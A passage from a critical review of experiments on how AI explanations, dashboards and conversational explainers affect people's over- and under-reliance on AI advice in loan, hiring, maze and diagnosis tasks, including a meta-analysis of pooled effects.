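The agent's users followed about 93 per cent of the wrong advice. Their RSR was significantly lower than that of dashboard users, but not significantly lower than that of users of the two rule-based chats. He and colleagues write that the agent "amplified over-reliance", which is a fair claim relative to the dashboard but too strong relative to the rule-based chats.

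All these figures for wrong advice come from the same three applications, no matter how many people judged them. The dashboard might have done better with other mistakes, such as one that a quick test in the what-if editor would expose.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) should not count as independent support for the Delft results unless someone can explain why its numbers match theirs. It describes an experiment in which 57 people checked alerts about attacks on drones and were given no explanation, a dashboard or a chat. The reported averages and standard deviations for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR are identical to those of the Delft control, dashboard and agent groups. The test statistics are also identical, although He and colleagues calculated theirs from five groups and 306 people. Two separate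 experiments would practically never produce such a match.

### Understanding and trust in the loan study

In their abstract, He and colleagues write that the conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Their tests give this little support. Neither people's ratings of how well they understood the AI nor any of the three trust scores differed significantly between the dashboard and the rule-based chats. The researchers nevertheless call their hypothesis about trust partly supported, because the chat groups' average on one score was marginally higher. They found no support for their hypotheses that chat would lead to more appropriate reliance than the dashboard, or that the evaluative version would improve on the guided one.

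People with the dashboard or a rule-based chat rated the AI as easier to understand and predict than the control group, who saw the advice alone. They did not rate it as significantly more reliable or say that they trusted it significantly more. Dashboard users apparently felt they could see how the AI worked and then followed nearly all of its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

He and colleagues also tried to measure understanding without relying on participants' self-ratings. They compared the three features each participant had named with the features that SHAP ranked highest. The agent's users scored significantly worse than users of the other interfaces. But participants had named the features behind their own decisions, so the score reflects how closely their reasoning resembled the AI's. An officer who knew that the AI overrated income, and ignored income for that reason, would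 get a low score.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand complicated things in much more detail than they do. Psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this illusion in 2002. In their experiments, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, tried to write down how one works, and then lowered their ratings. On this account, someone who clicks through charts and counterfactuals similarly feels that they understand the AI, and mistakes that feeling for a reason to believe its advice.

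Some of the Delft data are consistent with an illusion of understanding. Participants who reported better understanding, more useful explanations or more trust tended to agree with the AI more often and to have a lower RSR. But the study did not measure the illusion, which would have required comparing what people thought they understood with what they could explain or predict. A general inclination to trust automation could also explain the correlations, more simply and without any illusion, because participants who had it gave higher ratings on most of the questionnaires and relied more on the AI.

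The agent group is a bigger problem for this account. If a false sense of understanding drives over-reliance, the agent's users, who over-relied most, should have felt that they understood the AI best. Yet they gave it somewhat lower trust ratings, including for how understandable and predictable it was, than users of the dashboard and the other chats did. These differences were not significant, but they were the opposite of what this account predicts.

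Tiredness may have played a part instead. He et al. had planned for 30 minutes at £8 an hour, but agent users spent an average of 62 minutes, so their basic pay fell below £4 an hour. Participants who had already worked past the planned 30 minutes, with 5 pence at stake on the next application, had an incentive to accept the AI's advice and move on.

### What came with the dashboard

We can't tell which part of the dashboard changed people's behaviour in the Delft study, because no group saw only one kind of explanation. Dashboard users had five kinds, while the control group had none. Dashboard users could also choose what to look at and edit the profile, and they spent 12 minutes longer on the study. They got a tutorial on the interface, while the control group saw only a practice example.

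The chat groups took much longer than the dashboard group, but the switch fraction was 0.57 or 0.58 in all four groups with explanations. The extra time therefore made little difference to how often people switched, and so did the way they reached the explanations, whether through tabs, buttons or typed questions. This suggests the cause was something the four interfaces had in common. It could be the number of explanations, a particular kind of explanation, or just the presence of extra material beside the advice.

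To find out, researchers would have to compare the advice alone to the advice with one fixed panel, with five fixed panels and with five interactive panels, and record how long people spent on each. No study has done this for loan decisions, but other studies have varied some of these factors separately.

### More material on a fixed display

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 274 people identified the species of birds in 12 photographs and could revise each answer after seeing the AI's. The AI was right about seven of the 12 birds. One group saw the photograph with the pixels that most influenced the AI's answer highlighted, another saw two similar pictures from the AI's training data, and a third saw the similar pictures with their important pixels highlighted. People had no panels to open.

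| Display | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both combined | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

The researchers found no evidence that the combination was better than examples alone, and too little evidence to conclude that it was worse. Assuming groups of equal size, RSR with the combination was probably between 17 points lower and 4 points higher than with examples alone, so the combination could still be considerably harmful. The researchers suggest that people had too much to take in, but did not measure this. The study is also a weak test of dashboards, because the combined display mostly repeated the same information in another form, whereas dashboard panels add new information.

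In the used-car study in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants received an AI's advice on 16 cars. Half saw only its overall advice, while the other half also saw its separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. Within each half, some participants also got a written explanation for each assessment they saw.

Adding the separate assessments led people to follow 75 per cent of right advice instead of 70, but to reject only 36 per cent of wrong advice instead of 42. Both changes were significant. With the fullest display, which had three assessments and three explanations, people followed 77 per cent of right advice, up from 68 per cent with the barest display, and 65 per cent of wrong advice, up from 56. People's accuracy still rose by five points because the AI was usually right.

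This result resembles the one from the Delft dashboard, but here the display was fixed. Extra material can evidently increase reliance on both right and wrong advice even when the material isn't interactive.

The effect of showing the two assessments separately came entirely from cars on which they agreed. For those cars, people who could see the agreement rejected only 25 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who could not. Seeing the assessments conflict made almost no difference, although a conflict seems an obvious reason to reconsider. Agreement did not indicate here that the advice was right, and because both assessments came from the same model, they could easily share a mistake.

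The researchers suggest that people learned more about the system but got no new evidence about the car. A buyer who reads that the photographs also indicate a reasonable price learns how the AI interpreted them, but could already see the photographs. The panels of a loan dashboard have the same limitation, and they will usually agree with one another because they all describe one model. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the car buyers saw additional verdicts, and a plot of how income affects a score is not a verdict.

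### More control over the same explanations

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, varied control while keeping the kind of information the same. They gave 64 students half an hour to work out how an AI classified ten cases. The features were called A to E so that nobody could rely on knowledge of loans or medicine. All the students could request new sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group had fixed settings, another had settings that the program changed at random each time, and the third had sliders to make changes to a feature more or less likely or rule them out.

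| | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Test score out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings and found the work more demanding and frustrating. On a test, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they had learned which features mattered, how the AI would classify new cases and which change would reverse its answer.

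Students with sliders rated their own understanding significantly lower than students with fixed settings. Kölmel et al. suggest that the group with the least control may have had an illusion of explanatory depth, because it felt more confident without knowing more. He et al. had used the same illusion to explain over-reliance on interactive displays. Since the illusion can explain both patterns, it has little predictive value. The students who experimented with the sliders may simply have noticed how much they had not worked out yet.

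If control lowers people's confidence in their own understanding, the interactive side of a dashboard could protect against over-reliance. This would fit the used-car study, where the material itself persuaded people. But it is a guess, because the students made no decisions with AI advice and even the group with fixed settings had some interaction. The AI was also simple enough for most students to do well on the test, which left little room for the sliders to help.

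### Inspecting the data

Outside research on explanations, a dashboard usually means a screen of charts and tables showing business data, such as a factory's output and energy use. There may be no AI model behind it to explain.

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, compared a data dashboard with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Twenty people, mostly computer science students, used both to answer questions about an invented factory, such as which machine wasted the most energy while idle. Twelve rated the chatbot as more useful and two the dashboard. If speed mattered, 15 would choose the chatbot and three the dashboard. If they needed to be confident, 18 would choose the dashboard and the other two would choose both.

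In interviews, participants said they could see the underlying numbers on the dashboard and check how an answer followed from them, whereas they had to either believe the chatbot's answer or ask about it again.

These are stated preferences, and the study did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers. The preferences also depend on how the question is worded. Eight people named the chatbot and eight the dashboard when asked which interface they had felt more confident in. One of the researchers holds a senior position at Zerynth, the company that makes the dashboard, though the chatbot was the research team's own.

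People here valued access to the facts behind an answer, which the Delft dashboard did not add. Its panels let users inspect the model, but comparing the AI's advice with its own feature weights does not check that advice against anything outside the AI. A bank could add a panel showing the repayment records of similar past applicants. Loan officers might not make good use of it, though, since the participants whom Cau and Spano showed similar past applications did not make better decisions as a result.

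People may prefer to have both a dashboard and a chat assistant. Barbu and colleagues gave five people with health-care backgrounds one of each for the same heart-disease model, with the same explanation methods in both. All three interviewees wanted the two combined. They found the chat easier to start with, and liked the dashboard because it showed information about the patient and about the model in general side by side.

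The design of that assistant is more interesting than the preferences of five people. Its language model selects the explanation method but never receives the result, which the program displays through fixed templates. Users can ask questions in their own words, but the language model cannot turn the result into a persuasive story, as the Delft agent could. An experiment comparing the two designs on the same decisions could show whether the Delft agent's users gave up their right answers because asking was easy or because the replies were fluent.

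## Why displays change reliance, and when

Some displays helped people reject wrong advice, while others led them to accept more of it, and many had no clear effect. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the remedy depends on which one is right. If loan officers ignore explanations because checking them is too much work, a bank should make them easier to check. But if officers take any explanation as proof that the AI is good, easier explanations could lead them to accept more wrong advice.

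### Cheaper checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) explains over-reliance in terms of effort. A user can follow the advice with almost no effort, check it, or do the whole task alone. People weigh the effort of each option against what a right answer is worth to them, much as in Holstein and colleagues' formula for payment. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task. If checking takes as long as deciding alone, people will often just follow the advice.

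Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn path made no notable difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance, with an estimated effect of 1.74 (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this is in log-odds, as seems likely, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the path. The estimate for medium mazes was smaller, and its interval included zero. This pattern fits the account, although the researchers did not report a direct test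 of whether the effect was larger in the largest mazes than in medium ones.

They then varied the cost of checking:

- Another 170 people got the path in words, such as "left, up, right". They over-relied more than people who saw it drawn, and about as much as people who saw only the answer.
- For 15 people, the drawn path turned blue once it had crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong exit.
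- When the bonus for a right answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, over-reliance fell among 114 people, as the account predicts.

The researchers recruited the people with written paths after the first experiment, so that comparison was not randomized. These are still the most direct tests of any proposed cause, because the researchers changed how much effort checking took while keeping the information nearly the same.

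Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's advice, and that whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant. They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science. It can take very long to find out whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring. A path through a maze is also easy to check. However, a failed check does not always show that the advice is wrong. If the AI's path to an exit crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another path might still lead to the same exit.

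Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's advice and confidence. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known, so the list illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

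Loan decisions are a hard case for any display, because nobody can verify when the loan is decided whether the applicant will repay. A feature-importance explanation might show that the AI has misread a payslip, and a counterfactual might show that it gives far too much weight to a postcode. A loan officer can check for such errors, but most bad loans presumably don't involve an error visible in the file. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations of loan advice should usually do little to help officers tell good advice from bad.

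### A sign of competence

An explanation may also persuade people regardless of its content. Users see that the system can give reasons, conclude that it is competent, and so check its advice less and follow it more often. If so, explanations should increase reliance on both right and wrong advice, and an empty explanation should increase it almost as much as a real one.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with help from an AI. Of them, 102 also saw a feature-importance explanation. The researchers recorded when people changed their first judgment to match the AI's. The AI was normally right 98 per cent of the time, so the researchers tampered with its input until half of its advice was wrong.

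AI advice did more harm than good in this experiment. On average, participants switched from a right answer to wrong advice 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to right advice 0.6 times. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can add to the harm by changing how people perceive the AI. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both perceptions were associated with more harmful switches. Perceived transparency also had a direct effect towards fewer harmful switches, but the harmful effects were larger.

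The simple comparison between the groups is much less striking. Explanations correlated at only 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039 with helpful ones, and neither correlation is significant in a sample of 200. These correlations imply about 0.3 more harmful and 0.1 more helpful switches per person across the 12 cars. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that explanations worsened decisions.

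The chain is also uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility only after the last car, so people's decisions may have shaped their ratings, as in the fact-checking study. No group saw an empty explanation, so we cannot tell whether the explanations' content mattered.

Experiments with empty explanations are the best test of whether people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, and one of them found that people agreed with the AI more. The maze results are evidence against this idea. People who got a long written path accepted about as many wrong exits as people who got no explanation, even though a written path looks at least as thorough as a drawn one. They had practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether their answers were right. People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence mainly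 when they have no better evidence of how good the system is, but no experiment here has tested this.

### Confirmed and violated expectations

A third account is based on the user's expectations. A recruiter reads a CV and forms an impression of the applicant before seeing the AI's score. If the score is far from that impression, the recruiter is surprised, trusts the system less and moves away from the score. An explanation should strengthen this reaction when the advice is wrong by showing where the AI misread the CV.

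In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six applicants for a job in insurance and finance from 0 to 100. Each CV came with an algorithm's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw bars for five features, such as grades and English skills. When the score was too low, the bars were too, and participants could see the contradiction by comparing them with the CV. For example, one applicant had an above-average final grade, but the bar for that grade was strongly negative.

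People did notice the wrong scores, rating them as more unexpected than the accurate ones (3.36 compared with 2.74 out of 5). Their own ratings differed from the wrong scores by 26.9 points, compared with 14.7 for the accurate ones. In the researchers' model, surprise accounted for 5.3 points of this 12.3-point difference.

However, the explanations did not make the wrong scores more surprising. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, while explanations made no significant difference for accurate scores. The paper reports p < 0.001 for this interaction, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.007, which is still significant.

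Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that explanations convinced people regardless of their content. People who saw explanations felt they understood the algorithm better but were no better at resisting its mistakes. That would support the second account. But the bars also gave people five more pieces of negative information about the applicant, and those who did not compare them carefully with the CV may have believed them. Here too, a group with empty explanations would have helped distinguish between these possibilities.

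The evidence that surprise causes people to move away from a score is also indirect. Participants rated their surprise after rating the applicant, so someone who had just given a very different rating might call the algorithm's score unexpected. The researchers also preregistered a different model and only later made surprise the central link. For a more direct test, they could first ask people for their reasons, then randomly show them explanations that agree or disagree with those reasons, for both right and wrong advice.

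### Suspicion of persuasion

Users might also recognise an explanation as an attempt to persuade them. Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, apply the persuasion knowledge model, a theory of how people respond when they recognise such an attempt. An explainer that converses in natural language seems more human than a chart. This affects whether users think it is trying to help or persuade them, which in turn affects how much they rely on it. If they suspect persuasion, they would presumably discount its advice even when it is right.

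This is still a hypothesis. Lomo and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 people look for fake hotel reviews with static or interactive explanations, but their summary reports no results. A year earlier, Lomo and Singh (2025) proposed a similar comparison in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*. They expected conversation to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but they also reported no results.

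The loan study at Delft provides little evidence that suspicion protects people from following wrong advice. Participants who could type questions to a language model followed about 93 per cent of the wrong advice, more than users of any other display. But they may not have been suspicious, and nobody asked them what they thought the explainer was trying to do. To test whether suspicion helps, researchers would have to give everyone the same conversation and vary only what people believe about its purpose. For example, they could tell half the participants that the developers had trained the explainer to increase acceptance of the advice.

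### AI confidence and need for cognition

An AI's stated confidence also affects reliance, perhaps more than the choice of explanation does. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed data from 242 people, 146 from their loan study and 96 from a study of job applications. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw how much each feature contributed, while others saw a rule or a summary of how the model works.

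When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a right decision by 2.8 compared with low confidence. Feature importance multiplied them by about 1.5 compared with the rules and summaries (p = 0.03). The published estimates imply these shares of right decisions:

| AI right | Rule or summary | Feature importance |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 49% | 59% |
| High confidence | 73% | 81% |

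These figures show only that people accepted correct advice more often. An AI can also be confident and wrong, and Cau and Spano did not analyse those cases separately. If people follow confident advice whether or not it is correct, showing confidence helps only to the extent that the AI is correct more often when it is confident. The analysis also did not include a group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

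When the AI's answer was wrong and its confidence was low, the effect of the explanation depended on the user's need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, measured by questionnaire. Among people with a low need for cognition, 11 per cent copied the wrong answer when shown feature importance, compared with 28 per cent when shown a rule or summary. Among people with a high need, the figures were 24 and 17 per cent. Cau and Spano suggest that people with a high need for cognition engage more deeply with an explanation and convince themselves that it is right.

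The result comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the published coefficients, which imply that people in the hiring task copied between 62 and 81 per cent of such answers. The two tasks may differ a lot. Both sets of figures show the same reversal, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Vasconcelos and colleagues measured need for cognition too. In the largest mazes, they found no sign that it changed the effect of explanations. In the medium mazes, an exploratory analysis found that explanations helped people with a higher need for cognition less. This is compatible with Cau and Spano's finding that explanations help people with a low need more. Neither study justifies giving loan officers different displays based on a personality test.

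### Two kinds of difficulty

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite of the maze results, which suggest that explanations help most with hard tasks. Its 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. The AI's prediction appeared above the text, and 97 participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong and on which most people in a preliminary study had disagreed with it.

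The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is the lowest possible share with five options. A biography has a difficulty of 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are evenly split. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.10 to 0.66.

Highlights reduced agreement with wrong advice on easy biographies, but the benefit disappeared as difficulty rose (p = 0.039 for the interaction). According to the published estimates, the effect reversed at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60 per cent of people agree without help. Highlights cut the odds of accepting the wrong answer by a factor of about 2.4 on the easiest biography and raised them by a factor of about 1.4 on the hardest.

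These figures come from a fitted curve and are less certain than they look. When Zhang and colleagues divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant difference between the displays within any group. The interaction was not significant for accuracy either (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues did not analyse the cases where the AI was correct, so highlights could have made people reject more correct advice on easy biographies.

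Zhang and colleagues point out that "difficulty" means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes more effort to solve, but it has one clear solution, and a drawn path saves most of the work of finding it. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits several professions. Highlighted words don't show which profession is right, and a reader without a firm view of their own has nothing to check the highlights against. Both results therefore fit the idea that explanations help when people can use them to check the advice.

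Loan applications are probably more like biographies than mazes, so explanations would help loan officers most in clear cases where the AI has made an obvious mistake, and least in borderline cases, where officers would most like help.

### The user's current trust

The same explanation can help a sceptical user and harm a trusting one. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore tested explanations that adapt to the user's trust. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and everyone worked through 30 cases. Each case followed the two-step procedure, with the AI's confidence shown beside its answer. Participants then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

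Doctors' trust in the AI after one case predicted how much they relied on it in the next. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Some of this may reflect differences between doctors, since sceptical doctors will contribute most of the low-trust cases.

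The adaptive system responded to both problems. If trust was 4 or lower, it added a few sentences in support of the AI's answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of text. Compared with no explanations, Srinivasan and Thomason report these changes:

| | Supporting text at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
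| Error it targets | Under-reliance: 13–31% lower | Over-reliance: 10–23% lower |
| Both errors together | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Final accuracy | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

The ranges cover science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident AI, and diagnoses. The figures are for cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI and the user's trust was low enough or high enough for the system to intervene.

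The row that combines both errors is the most informative. Srinivasan and Thomason add the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that they accepted. A display that raises acceptance of right and wrong advice equally leaves this total unchanged. The total did change with these explanations, so they did more than raise or lower reliance overall.

Explanations were less helpful when they appeared every time. Always showing a supporting explanation made the doctors' decisions less accurate, and in one of the science tasks it increased under-reliance among people with low trust. The researchers suspect that people stopped believing the explanations because they saw a supporting one for every wrong answer.

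Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants with supporting text had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause without an explanation also reduced errors when trust was high. At low trust, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help, but it appeared before the advice, when users had nothing to consider yet.

Another weakness of these comparisons is that an explanation can change later trust, and so change which people and cases count as "low trust". The groups in the table may therefore differ in more than the display, even though the researchers assigned participants at random.

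The system needs to know the user's trust, which a bank would find hard to measure. Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone, and asking loan officers to rate their trust after every application would be tedious. Loan officers also rarely learn soon whether a decision was right, so their trust might not change in the same way.

### The pooled evidence

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments and gives more precise ones more weight. It pooled 33 studies, from 27 articles, that measured how often people made the right choice in a classification task. The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

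People with AI advice and explanations did better than people without AI (*g* = 0.52), but adding explanations to the advice had an effect of only 0.09, based on 7,706 participants. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is a gain of about 1.4 points. An experiment would need about 1,940 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which helps explain why single experiments so often find no effect.

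| Compared with advice alone | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Studies with a higher risk of bias, for instance because they did not report how they assigned people to groups, found larger benefits. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07 and no longer significant (p = 0.06).

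Chance accounted for about half of the variation between results. When Haag removed five unusual results, the share not due to chance fell from 50 to 15 per cent, and the average effect hardly changed.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation and concludes that type does not systematically affect performance. The data on counterfactual explanations are too limited to support such a firm conclusion, because the interval includes both a benefit and a harm of 0.2. The analysis had no separate category for contrastive explanations or dashboards. Haag suspects that the match between explanation and task matters more than the type. That would fit the results on mazes and biographies, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

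It is also hard to tell from accuracy why an explanation helped. When the AI is usually right, a display can raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI's advice more often, as in the used-car study. The small pooled gain could therefore reflect either persuasion or better checking.

### Whether explanations can calibrate reliance

Fok and Weld claim that explanations foster appropriate reliance only in the rare cases where people can use them to verify the advice efficiently. The pooled result supports their view that explanations usually fail to do this, since a method that reliably helped people tell good advice from bad would probably have raised accuracy more. The drawn paths and the highlights on easy biographies fit the rare cases where explanations help.

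The adaptive explanations are harder to fit into the theory. A few sentences from GPT-4o can't prove a diagnosis, yet doctors made fewer errors when both kinds are counted together. Defenders of the theory could reply that the text pointed doctors to symptoms they could check for themselves. Verification is a matter of degree, as Fok and Weld acknowledge, but the theory becomes hard to refute if any explanation that works is later said to have allowed some verification. Researchers could avoid this by having independent judges rate how easily people can check each explanation before the experiment begins.

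Counterfactuals also seemed to help people resist wrong advice in the 2025 loan trial, and displays with reasons for and against each option have reduced over-reliance, though they have often increased under-reliance. These results suggest that explanations can improve reliance, but a bank that adds one without testing it should still expect little benefit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from influencing their results, and Srinivasan and Thomason used trust to decide when to show an explanation. Both studies found better decisions, but neither tested whether explanations calibrate trust, bringing people's opinion of the AI closer to its real accuracy.
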